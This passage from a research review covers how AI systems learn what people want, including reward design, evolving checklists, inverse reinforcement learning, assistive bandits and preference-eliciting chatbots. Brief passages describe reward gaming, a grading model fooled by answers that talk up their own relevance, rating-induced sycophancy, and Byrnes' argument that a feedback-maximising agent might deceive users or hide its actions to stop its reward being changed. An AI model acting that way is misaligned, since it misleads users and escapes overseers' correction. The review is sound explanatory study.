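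Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express a preference but not the preference itself. That is reasonable in a game where the researchers have just taught everyone what each coin is worth, but less certain for the speech. The brother might choose one draft if asked "Which opening would get more laughs?" and another if asked "Which opening would you be prouder of?", and choosing may also affect what he wants later.

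### Experts who write rewards by trial and error

Engineers who write rewards by hand also rely on reactions to examples. They write a rule, train a system on it, watch what the system does, and change the rule. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, note that this is the usual way to design rewards and that even specialists make mistakes with it.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Serena Booth and colleagues found that experts tended to adjust a reward until it worked with the learning program they were using. The same reward could then do badly with another program, because the experts had fitted it to the behaviour they happened to see. They also tended to judge how good each situation was on its own, whereas a learning program maximises the total over time. Suppose an engineer gives a delivery robot 1 point whenever it enters the right corridor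 and 5 points for delivering the parcel. Each number looks sensible, but the robot can earn 10 points by walking in and out of the corridor ten times without delivering anything.

These experts knew what the task was, so their errors came from translating it into numbers. Rani and colleagues tested whether people with no AI training could do this translation. Participants tried to write either a goal or a reward that would produce a given behaviour. They did about equally well with both, although they strongly preferred writing goals. This is encouraging for cases where someone has a behaviour in mind. Rani and colleagues call a specification incomplete if it would also allow behaviour other than the target. By that definition, nobody can check whether Ruth's instructions about Tom's privacy are complete, because she has no target yet.

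### Checklists that change during training

A reward can become outdated during training even if the person's standard stays the same, because the system starts to produce things that nobody has judged. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start. In the video game Pong, the resulting system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The early comparisons had captured only part of the true reward. Collecting comparisons throughout training worked better.

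Developers who use checklists as rewards have the same difficulty, and several groups now revise the checklist during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a checklist that people have written for each question. At each training step, the current model and an earlier version answer the question. Another language model compares the answers and turns differences that the checklist doesn't cover into new items with weights. Comparing eight pairs of answers typically adds about eight items.

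Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the list rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Another adds a correct but irrelevant remark about solubility. Both get full marks until a new item on the list distinguishes them. New items can also catch tricks that develop during training, such as answers that get undeserved marks from the grading model by saying how relevant they are. Rezaei and colleagues report improvements of up to 8% over training on the fixed lists alone.

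They also give a mathematical reason for adding items. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum over a complete set of criteria, some on the list and some missing:

true reward = (weights × marks for listed items) + (weights × marks for missing items)

Training on the list alone pushes the model in a slightly wrong direction at each step. Rezaei and colleagues prove that this error is at most a certain multiple of the total weight of the missing items, so adding missing items to the list lowers the limit. The proof assumes that the complete set exists before training begins. If the brother has not decided whether his father belongs in the speech, there is no missing item with a weight to recover, and a language model that adds one makes the decision for him.

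*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces items instead of only adding them. The method scores eight answers to the same request and trains the model towards those that score above the group's average. An item on which all eight get full marks raises every score equally, so the model learns nothing from it. If all eight drafts of the brother's speech name both partners, for example, the program can check something else instead. The method replaces up to three such items at a time and keeps the rest.

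Tian and colleagues tested this on video scripts. In one case, all eight scripts earned full marks for including everything the user had requested. The replacement item was whether the events made sense as cause and effect. One script dropped to zero because it explained its ghost as a fear of failure but left the supernatural events unexplained. Another kept full marks because its ending accounted for the earlier clues.

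| Training method | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No training on scripts | 63.7 |
| Fixed checklist for each request | 72.0 |
| New items that reward a good quality | 74.0 |
| New items that penalise a flaw | 75.8 |

A creative request has many good answers, so penalising flaws may work better because it doesn't prescribe how to fix them. The brother's "not too soppy" has the same advantage but is too vague to grade.

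GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacement items and gave the scores in the table, so the gain of 3.8 points over fixed checklists could partly reflect that model's biases. A small test with people supports the result. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts, with three judging each pair and none knowing which method had produced which script. The majority preferred the revised-checklist script in 38 pairs and the fixed-checklist script in 13. On two general writing tests, the gains were much smaller (for example, 8.34 against 8.26 out of 10). Revision can also lower scores. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier methods of changing the checklist during training, and both scored slightly below the fixed checklists.

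In both methods, a language model adds items to the checklist based on how the outputs differ, and nobody asks the user whether the new items matter to them. Adding items this way helps when almost anyone would agree with the new item, such as a plot that makes sense, but it doesn't track changes in what a particular person wants.

### Learning a checklist from someone's comments

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) starts from a person's reactions instead. Experts often comment in the margins of drafts without writing down their general standards. A language model reads a collection of these comments and drafts a checklist that would explain them. It then uses the checklist to predict what the expert wrote about other passages. A second model scores each prediction from 0 to 10. When a prediction misses, the program revises the checklist items that led to it. The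 process runs for ten rounds.

On passages held back for testing, predictions averaged 2.90 without a checklist, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 with the final version. For one reviewer of research proposals, the checklist grew from five items to nine. The new items covered, for example, literature reviews that list papers without comparing them, and one item recorded what the reviewer praised. Models also improved poor drafts more when they revised them with the final checklists than without one.

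The averages make the method look better at learning from real people's comments than has yet been shown. Only two of the nine tasks used comments people had written during real reviews. On those, the score rose from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. In the other seven, a language model had written the comments from an existing checklist, which makes the checklist easier to recover. The largest gain, from 1.18 to 7.43, came from one of these seven tasks, which Yoshida and colleagues present as a proof of concept.

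A checklist learned from comments has an advantage over a reward model because the person can read it. If the brother had marked up six drafts and the program produced the rule "avoids jokes about the groom's job", he could say that he had nothing against such jokes and that those particular ones were weak. But he might also accept the rule just because it sounds plausible, as people did when they explained choices they had never made.

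### A reward that follows the user's feedback

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a more ambitious kind of revision in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). A user gives an AI agent a broad goal, such as improving their fitness. A neural network selects relevant measurements, such as heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and combines them into a reward. The user says from time to time how satisfied they are, and the network changes how it combines the measurements in response.

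This puts one learning process inside another. In the inner process, the agent learns to maximise a reward based on measurements. The outer process adjusts that reward to increase the user's satisfaction. Suppose the network starts by weighting sleep and steps equally. The agent learns to maximise that reward and fills the user's evenings with long walks. The user reports being exhausted, so the network raises the weight on sleep to 70%, and the agent learns again under the new reward.

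The proposal suits people who can't specify what they want in advance. Users don't have to know at the start how many steps are worth an hour of sleep, and they react after living with the result for a few weeks instead of after watching a two-second clip. A little feedback can also guide a lot of learning. Silver and Sutton suggest that the same process could correct dangerous mistakes. For example, if an AI system told to make paperclips began to use up the world's resources, signs of human concern would change its reward before it went too far.

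In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that this leaves the hard part unsolved. A capable agent trying to maximise a signal will look for loopholes, and if the signal depends on what people say, deceiving or pressuring them may be easier than helping them. The agent may also foresee that signs of concern will lead people to change its reward. An agent that wants paperclips would then have a reason to prevent that change, for instance by hiding what it is doing until nobody can stop it.

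Byrnes's objection is strongest against agents that understand their own situation and plan far ahead. For weaker systems, correcting the reward after a complaint may work well enough, since a fitness app can't do much to stop its user from complaining. But feedback can go wrong even when the system doesn't plan. For example, training on users' ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

The proposal also requires the network to identify what a person is dissatisfied with. Suppose Ruth is annoyed when the app warns her that she has nearly spent her budget. She may want fewer warnings, or she may want the warning and be annoyed at how much she has spent. If the network treats every bad mood as a correction, it will gradually remove the feature she asked for.

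### Outcomes that nobody sees, or sees too late

All of these methods learn from examples the system produces. The best speech for the brother might be built around a letter his sister wrote to him when she was nine. If no draft uses the letter, no comparison can favour it, and the reward model may not score it highly. More comparisons between the same kinds of draft won't help. Revised checklists have the same weakness. Rezaei and colleagues make it part of their method by instructing the model to base every new item on one of the answers it is given.

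A person who knows what they want can partly make up for this. In a driving game that Christiano and colleagues used, the system rarely overtook another car by chance, so it learned little from the game's own score. The human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the system did better than one trained on the real score. The brother could do the same if he remembered the letter, by preferring drafts that came closer to a childhood story, but he can't guide the system towards an idea that hasn't occurred to him.

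Other outcomes appear among the examples, but people can't judge them by looking. In the game Q*bert, the system never got past the first level when it learned from human comparisons, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that the short clips were confusing and hard to evaluate. Longer clips gave people more context but took longer to watch. A longer clip wouldn't be enough for Ruth to judge the rule for leftover money, because its effect shows only after several months, when she and Tom have either saved for a holiday or argued about who spent the surplus. The program will record her choice as soon as she picks the rule that looks fairer on the screen. The most informative reaction to the brother's speech will come from the eighty guests after he has given it.

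## What can an AI infer from people who are still learning what they want?

Building a reward from reactions requires people to judge examples. An AI system could instead learn from what people do anyway. If Tom orders pasta through an AI system every Friday, it can infer that he likes pasta without asking him to compare it with anything. But perhaps he orders pasta only because the one time he tried the curry, it arrived cold. His orders would then reflect what he has learned so far, and he might enjoy the curry more if he tried it again.

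### Watching someone who already knows

The standard way to infer rewards from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain what someone does. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the behaviour was already optimal. Even under that assumption, many rewards fit. For example, a reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, because no alternative would get a higher reward. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

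Later versions allow for random mistakes by the person, with serious mistakes less likely than minor ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the method's success with self-driving cars, which can use a reward inferred from expert drivers in places where those experts never drove. The assumption suits expert drivers, who know where they are going and how bad a collision would be, much better than it suits Tom, who is still learning what he likes when he places his second order from a new restaurant.

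*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that people shouldn't always behave as if nobody were watching. For example, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible doesn't show a robot where to find the spare coffee. The paper therefore models the person and the robot as partners in a game. Both are scored by the person's reward, which the person knows from the start and the robot has to work out.

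In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and the robot doesn't know it. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. But a robot that saw two staples would make 90 staples, worth 45.9, whereas a robot that saw one of each would make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 at first but gains 4.1 from the robot's work. The person does better by teaching the robot in this way whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

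The game gives people a reason to teach, but they can teach only because they know θ exactly, and θ never changes. Newer work mostly still assumes that people know their own reward. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) dropped the requirement that the person act rationally, but relied on the person's full knowledge of the reward to speed up the calculation. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended the approach to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but the person in its model still knows which goal is theirs. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the same assumption.

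### An assistant for someone who is still finding out

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, removed it. A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of learning by trial and error, named after slot machines. A player faces several machines without knowing how well each one pays, and can find out only by playing them. Chan and colleagues added an assistant, so that each round has three steps:

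1. The person asks for an option, based on how earlier ones turned out.
2. The AI carries out the request or chooses a different option.
3. The person experiences the result. The AI knows which option it chose, but not how much the person enjoyed it.

Tom is in this position with the restaurant, since he doesn't yet know which dish he would enjoy most and the AI can't taste his dinner. Suppose the pasta is always worth 0.5 to him. The curry is worth 1 when it arrives hot, which happens 80% of the time, and 0 when it arrives cold, so it is worth 0.8 on average. Each pasta dinner therefore gives him 0.3 less than the curry would on average.

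If Tom already knew that he preferred the curry, he would be easy to help. Say he asks for it 70% of the time and for pasta on random whims. An AI that carried out every request would cost him 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 per dinner for ever. Chan and colleagues prove that an AI can do much better by ordering whichever dish he has asked for most often so far. The whims are soon outnumbered, and the expected loss over all the dinners he will ever order is at most:

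0.3 / (√0.7 − √0.3)² ≈ 3.6

A person who starts out ignorant and learns by trying things can't match this, because their total loss keeps growing, though more and more slowly.

Ordering whatever the person requests most often can also work when that person is still learning. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss per round shrinks to zero as long as the person asks for the best option most often, which a learner may not do.

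### Giving up on the better option

Suppose Tom has never tried the curry. He orders it first and keeps ordering it while its average is at least 0.5. If the average falls below that, he switches to pasta. Pasta never disappoints him, so he has no reason to go back to the curry.

Tom gives up as soon as cold curries outnumber hot ones. Let *x* be the probability that this ever happens. Either the first curry is cold, with probability 0.2, or it is hot and the cold ones later gain two places, with probability *x*². So:

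*x* = 0.2 + 0.8*x*²

The solutions are 0.25 and 1, and 0.25 is the right one because hot curries are more common than cold ones. So a quarter of people in Tom's position will abandon the better dish for good. If the AI only carries out requests, the long-run loss averages 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 per dinner.

Ordering the dish Tom has requested most often doesn't solve the problem. If the first curry is cold, Tom asks for pasta next, and each dish has one request. An AI that breaks the tie by following his latest request will order pasta, he will like it well enough to keep asking for it, and neither of them will choose curry again. Chan and colleagues prove that ordering the most requested option can fail permanently for a learner who always asks for whichever option has been best so far. Tom's random whims cancelled out as his requests accumulated, but more requests won't correct this mistake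 because he no longer tries curry.

### Trying the curry again

The AI can remedy this by continuing to explore some of the time. Chan and colleagues prove that an AI can bring the average loss down to zero for anyone who asks most often for the option with the best average so far. The AI keeps trying every option on a schedule, at longer and longer intervals, and in all other rounds it chooses the option the person has requested most often. It never needs to see the results, because the person sees them and changes their requests.

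In a simple version for Tom, the AI orders the curry on dinners 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on, and otherwise carries out his requests. When he gives up on the curry, he has had exactly one more cold curry than hot. The next scheduled curry has an 80% chance of arriving hot. If it does, his average returns to 0.5 and he starts asking for curry again. He might give up again later, but the scheduled orders never stop, so his average for the curry approaches 0.8 and eventually stays above 0.5.

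Now suppose Tom was right to give up, because this restaurant's curry arrives hot only 20% of the time. Each scheduled trial then loses him 0.3 on average. The nine trials in the first 100 dinners lose him up to 2.7, and the 99 trials in the first 10,000 lose him about 30, or 0.003 per dinner. The AI has to accept this loss because it can't tell from Tom's first few requests whether he was right or just unlucky.

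Tom also loses some control. He asked for pasta and got curry, and this could happen four times in the first 25 dinners. The model includes only how good the dinner was, not his wish to decide for himself, and it doesn't require the AI to tell him what it is doing. A real person might resent the substitution, cancel the account, or start choosing requests to outwit the AI, in which case his requests would no longer show what he had learned.

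The AI could suggest the curry instead of ordering it, perhaps by saying, "It's been a while since you tried this. Would you like it tonight?" Tom will still find out what the curry is like if he accepts it now and then, but if he always refuses, he may go on losing 0.3 per dinner. For a Friday dinner, most people would probably accept that risk so that Tom can choose for himself.

### A poor learner who is easy to help

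Chan and colleagues found that people who learn less well on their own can be easier to assist than better learners. Their example was people who stay with an option after a good result and switch after a bad one. Suppose Tom follows this rule, and the pasta is also all or nothing, and good half the time. On his own, he would stay with the curry for an average of five dinners at a time and with the pasta for two. He would therefore eat pasta 2/7 of the time, losing about 0.086 per dinner however much experience he had.

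But an AI can tell how each dinner went from Tom's next request. If it ordered curry and he asks for curry again, the dinner was good, and if he asks for pasta, it was bad. The AI has as much information as if it had tasted the food, so it can follow the best known strategy for a bandit problem. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can do as well as an ideal learner playing alone. They also show that nobody can help a person whose requests carry too little information about which option is best, however well that person learns. Tom again gives up some control, since the AI treats his request as a report on the last dinner and may order something else.

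Chan and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated people, who chose among four options for 50 rounds. The researchers trained one AI to help each type of learner and another on the assumption that the person already knew the best option and sometimes made mistakes.

| How the simulated person chooses | Gain in points if the AI models their learning | Gain if the AI assumes they already know |
|---|---|---|
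| Takes the best option so far, with an occasional random choice | 2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a good result, switches after a bad one | 3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | 0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gives extra credit to options they are unsure about, with some noise | 2.43 | 1.28 |
| Learns almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Assuming that the learner already knew what they wanted was worse than giving no help in four of the five cases. The exception was the learner who gives extra credit to uncertain options. Other researchers have used this kind of learner to model human behaviour, so the mistake may be less harmful with real people than the other rows suggest. The small loss for the near-perfect learner arose because the training method was approximate.

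In another version, the AI had to decide each round whether to choose for the person or let them choose, and it could learn only from the rounds in which the person chose. An AI trained to help learners first tried all the options so that the person could experience them, then watched what the person chose, and finally chose for them. The AI that assumed the person already knew what they wanted skipped trying all the options.

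### What an AI can learn without stepping in

Chan and colleagues wanted to improve the person's results, so their AI didn't need to work out the whole reward. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the reward an observer can recover just by watching someone learn.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a film service watching a user who tries various genres before discovering that she likes thrillers. Suppose all we know is that her choices get better, so that her average loss shrinks to zero. The service can find her favourite by assuming that whatever she watched last is the best. But it can't find out how much she likes anything else. Someone who watches only thrillers may love them and hate everything else, or may like all genres equally, and either way she loses nothing by sticking to thrillers. They prove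 that no method can overcome this. Knowing only her favourite doesn't help the service much when no thriller is available.

The service can learn more if she keeps sampling every genre, because her less favoured choices supply the missing information. Suppose she chooses each genre with a probability proportional to exp(β × how much she currently thinks she likes it), where β measures how strongly her opinions guide her choices. If her opinions settle on the truth, the difference in how much she likes two genres is the logarithm of the ratio of their shares of her viewing, divided by β. With β = 1, a viewer who watches 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% dramas likes thrillers ln(60/30) ≈ 0.69 more than comedies, and comedies ln(30/10) ≈ 1.10 more than dramas.

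The calculation requires the service to know β. If β were 2, the same viewing record would imply differences half as large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) makes the stronger assumption that the observer knows both the rule by which the learner improves and how fast the learner applies it.

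### A rule written for other situations

People can also reveal what they want by writing a reward, even a faulty one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to cross dirt and grass, so she writes a reward that favours dirt paths over grass. The robot then meets lava, which her reward doesn't mention. If it follows the reward literally, it may drive into the lava.

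Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants in the situations she had in mind. They assume that she is more likely to write a rule if it leads to good behaviour, by her true standard, in those situations:

P(written rule | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the rule produces there)

Here β measures how good Alice is at writing rules. Suppose her true reward for a square of lava might be −10, 0 or +10. Her test map had no lava, so her written rule would have worked equally well in all three cases, and the robot cannot infer from it which is right. If driving around the lava lowers the reward by only 0.4, a robot that plans for the worst case will go around.

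In simulations, robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This was true even when they had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava, though they did worse if a program had first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The same caution would also make a robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a very simple model of designers' mistakes and did not test the method on rewards that people had written.

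Ruth probably had groceries and bills in mind when she asked to see spending by category. On this view, her request is good evidence about groceries but weak evidence about the payment to the jeweller. An AI that recognised this could ask before showing her the payment, which would be better than taking her literally. Planning for the worst doesn't settle what to do, because showing the payment could spoil a surprise and hiding it could damage her trust in Tom. Asking may not settle it either, because Ruth had no view about the jeweller. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the assumption that the designer knows the true reward, at least implicitly. That assumption fits Alice, who surely knew that she didn't want her robot to melt.

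### Telling wants from mistakes

Tom's pasta orders could mean that he prefers pasta or that he gave up on curry too soon. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this ambiguity extends well beyond cases like his. They divide a person into a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns those wants into actions, including any biases and mistakes), but an observer sees only the actions.

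Suppose the brother rejects every draft of his speech that mentions his father. At least four explanations fit:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| A speech without his father | Well |
| A speech with his father | Badly, because those drafts upset him |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed habit of rejecting such drafts |
| A speech with as much about his father as possible | By always picking what he wants least |

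All four predict the same choices, so more drafts can't help distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward is still possible if paired with a suitable planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit the same data, doesn't help here. Reversing both the wants and the method of choosing adds almost nothing to the length of the explanation, so explaining the brother's behaviour as perverse is about as simple as explaining it as sensible. Explaining it as habit is among the simplest options of all, because that needs only a description of what he does. An explanation that most people would find reasonable would also have to include a detailed description of his biases, which might cover how much grief affects his judgement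 and whether he is more easily upset at midnight. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore think that reasonable explanations are more complicated than the absurd ones, though they argue for this without proving it. Their proofs also depend on measuring simplicity in a suitable programming language.

Our assumptions about people lead us to dismiss the idea that the brother is perverse. His choices alone give us no reason to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, and they think people share many of them, since people often agree about who is being irrational. An AI would need some of them too. A developer could build in the assumption that people seldom work against their own aims, or that they choose worse when upset. Asking the brother for his reasons also requires an assumption, because his answer is just more behaviour to interpret, and it helps only if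 people usually mean what they say.

What an AI does can depend on what it assumes about the person's choices. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulated a person who undervalued risky options. The AI observed the type of result each choice produced, was given the exact formula for the person's caution, and corrected for that caution before choosing. When the risky option was better, the pair scored 84.1 on average and the person alone scored 82.0, a difference that could be due to chance. When the safe option was better, the person scored 161.4 alone and the pair scored 159.2. The paper treats the caution as a bias, but a real person might prefer steady results, in which case the AI would be disregarding part of what they want.

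In a short critique of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, Meaning Labs argues that a robot watching someone make coffee to please their boss cannot tell whether the person wants coffee, wants the boss to have coffee, or wants the boss to like them. It adds that people revise what they value as they grow, so a robot that closely fits their current behaviour may later be badly wrong about what they want.

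### Where real people don't fit

Chan and colleagues say that their simulated people followed simple rules and nobody knows exactly which rules real people follow. This matters because their AI could help the learner in the first row of the table only when it had the right model of how that person learned. With any of the four wrong models, its help left the learner between 0.1 and 2.2 points worse off.

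They also assume that trying an option leaves the situation as it was. That holds for a bad curry, which is over by Saturday. But if Ruth turns on private purchases for a fortnight and then finds out that Tom spent their holiday money, she can't restore the situation from before the trial. Similarly, the brother can't give the speech nine times on a schedule, though he can have as many drafts as he likes.

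The model requires that people learn from every experience how good it was. Tom knows at once whether his curry is cold. But people can be unsure whether an experience is good or bad, as were the students whom Ariely and colleagues invited to a poetry reading. If people are still unsure afterwards, their next request may reflect how someone described the experience to them.

For unformed preferences, the assumption that matters most is that there is a fixed reward to discover. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes it by letting the person's preference change every round. The paper gives learning methods that, in the long run, score at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would score. It also proves that no fast method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held belief about computation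 is false. However, these results assume that the person sees each new preference before acting and that all the preferences are set before the game begins. When preferences can depend on what happened in earlier rounds, the paper proves fundamental limits on how well an assistant can learn to help.

Ruth and Tom's preferences probably depend on earlier rounds. If the app starts with a month in which each sees everything the other buys, they may get used to it and find private purchases suspicious. If it starts with a month of privacy, they may come to think of their own spending as nobody else's business. Even if an AI scheduled trials of both arrangements perfectly and Ruth settled on one, the order of the trials might have determined her choice.

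## How can an AI help people find out what they want?

An AI that orders Tom another curry helps him find out what he likes, but it may not tell him it is doing so. An assistant that works through conversation can involve the person more openly. Asking questions suits unstated preferences, talking through examples can help with tacit ones, and showing several options can help with unformed ones.

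### Five minutes of questions

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could learn what people want by interviewing them. Each of 388 participants was given up to five minutes and one of three topics: which online articles they would like to read, when they thought it was acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what they thought a valid email address looked like. Participants then judged 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread or 54 possible addresses, and OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to predict their judgements.

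GPT-4 asked some participants open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and made up examples for a third group to judge. People in a comparison group each wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. Li and colleagues scored each method by the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 predicted an 80% chance that someone would want to read an article, the method scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they didn't. The main measure averaged the improvement in this score over the five minutes, so it favoured methods that learned quickly.

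By that measure, open questions did better than written paragraphs on articles and emails, and about as well on stealing bread. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less. Part of the advantage was speed, since the differences at the end of the five minutes were not always statistically reliable. When the later model GPT-4o made predictions from the same interviews, open questions still did better on articles but did worse on emails.

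Questions seem to help because people leave things out without noticing. In an illustrative example from Li and colleagues, someone writes that they like science and dislike finance, but doesn't mention that they read about tennis until the model asks about hobbies. Participants who had written a paragraph about their preferences in articles rated its coverage at 5.3 out of 7, then lowered the rating to 3.9 after seeing the test articles.

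Questions start to fail in the email task. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu", so the rule they stated wasn't the one they used. In this task, only the made-up examples reliably did better than giving GPT-4 no information about the person.

The interviews with GPT-4 didn't seem to change people's views. People who had been interviewed said yes to each test case about as often as people who had only written a paragraph. That comparison could miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out. Most people also know fairly well whether they enjoy articles about tennis, so the interviews may have had little to change.

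### Training a model to ask

Developers often train language models on the quality of single replies, which gives a model little reason to ask anything. A question produces no speech and no app, so it looks worse than even a mediocre attempt. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by scoring a reply according to what happens later in the conversation. A program simulates several ways the conversation could continue, scores each whole conversation against the user's goal, and takes the average:

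reward for a reply = average score of the simulated conversations that include it

Suppose Ruth asks for her spending app. If the model builds it at once, the budget month starts on the wrong day and she has to ask for a correction, so the simulated conversations average 0.5 (the scores here are invented). If the model first asks when she is paid, they average 0.8. Training on this reward would make the model more likely to ask first.

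In this calculation, the user has a complete goal before the conversation starts but hasn't stated all of it. That describes Ruth's payday well, but not the wording of the budget warning. If the model asks what wording she wants, she can only say "nothing naggy".

### Finding words for a standard

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tried to help people describe a standard by discussing examples with them. They showed 21 people at the University of Waterloo short scenes in which a blue character gathers apples on a grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner. Participants had to teach a language model what they meant by "respectful" behaviour, in four steps:

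1. The person comments on a few scenes that differ from one another.
2. The model suggests which features the person may be reacting to, and names others they could consider.
3. The person says which features matter, and can go back and revise the earlier comments.
4. The program finds the new scene that the model is least sure about and asks the person to judge it.

To find that scene, the program calculates:

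uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

If the model assigns a scene a 55% probability of being respectful, the uncertainty is 1 − |0.55 − 0.45| = 0.9. For a scene with a 95% probability, it is 0.1. The person's verdict on the first scene should therefore give the model more information.

The model then used the whole conversation to judge further scenes, acting as a reward model. Its accuracy, averaged over respectful and disrespectful scenes, was 68%, compared with 59% for a version that collected comments on scenes but didn't discuss features. In another study, nine people said what a self-driving car should do when it could not avoid harming someone. The discussion raised accuracy from 53% to 65%, though with so few people the gain was only borderline significant.

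People meant very different things by "respectful". One participant considered only whether the blue character stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven features, such as whether it collected rubbish before apples. A conventional reward model trained on everyone's judgements together scored 48%, no better than guessing. People agreed more about the car dilemmas, where a small network trained on 30 of a person's own judgements scored 79%, well above the discussion method. The discussion method used only six examples from each person, so it seems most useful when people disagree and have little time to label examples.

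Several participants changed their definition of respect during the conversation. Some met a scene that didn't fit their first rule, while others took up a feature that the model had suggested. Blair and colleagues treat this as a benefit of reflection. But the participants judged the test scenes straight after the discussion, so they may have been applying a rule they had just adopted. The model would then predict their judgments better whether or not the rule expressed what they cared about. The studies in which students analysed their reasons for liking a jam or a poster give some grounds for this worry. It would help to know whether participants still agreed with their new definition a week later.

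### A tree of undiscovered wishes

A discussion can't bring out the brother's standard concerning his father, because he doesn't have one. Kim and colleagues designed their training method for people who can't answer the assistant's questions, such as their invented essay writer, who could not say what tone she wanted. To simulate users who begin with vague wishes and discover more specific ones, they worked backwards from finished stories, news articles and drawings.

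A language model lists what is distinctive about a finished piece, then makes the list more general in stages, producing trees of wishes with the most general at the top. For a poem, one tree might start with "includes an animal", with "includes a pet" below it, and "includes a cat" and "the pet is indoors" below that. On average, each piece had about 27 wishes in five or six trees. When crowdworkers checked a sample of the links, they agreed about 85% of the time that the lower wish concerned the same aspect as the one above it. In about 85% of those cases, they also found the lower wish more specific.

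The simulated user starts with a few wishes from the tops of the trees and can express only the wishes they have discovered. A user who has discovered "pet" but not "cat" can't ask for a cat or answer "What kind of pet?" They discover "cat" if the assistant writes a poem with a cat in it or asks whether they would like a cat. They have to discover "pet" first, so the assistant has to work down the tree.

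Options that are related but wrong also help users discover what they want. Each undiscovered wish has a random threshold between 0 and 1, and each such option adds 0.25 towards it. Suppose the threshold for "cat" is 0.6. A draft with a dog leaves 0.35 to go. If the next reply offers a rabbit and a hamster, it adds 0.5, which passes the threshold, and the wish begins to emerge. The user can now hint at it, perhaps by asking for a more independent animal, but needs more examples before they can name it.

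The assistant's reward for each reply is:

reward = number of wishes newly discovered − penalty for length

In most of the training, the penalty was 0.001 for each token (a word or part of a word) beyond 250, up to a maximum of 1. A reply of 650 tokens that helps the user discover two wishes therefore earns 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. A short question that the user can't answer earns 0.

To create training data, Kim and colleagues had two existing models reply at each turn and recorded which reply received the higher reward. They used these conversations to train two small open models, Llama and Qwen. The table gives the results for Llama over five-turn conversations with new simulated users. The score counts only wishes that at least one but not all of the compared models discovered, and a score of 100 would mean discovering every one of these.

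| Version of Llama | Stories | News articles | Drawings | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 | 47.8 |
| With instructions to help users discover what they want | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 | 48.8 |
| CollabLLM | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| DiscoverLLM | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 | 51.8 |

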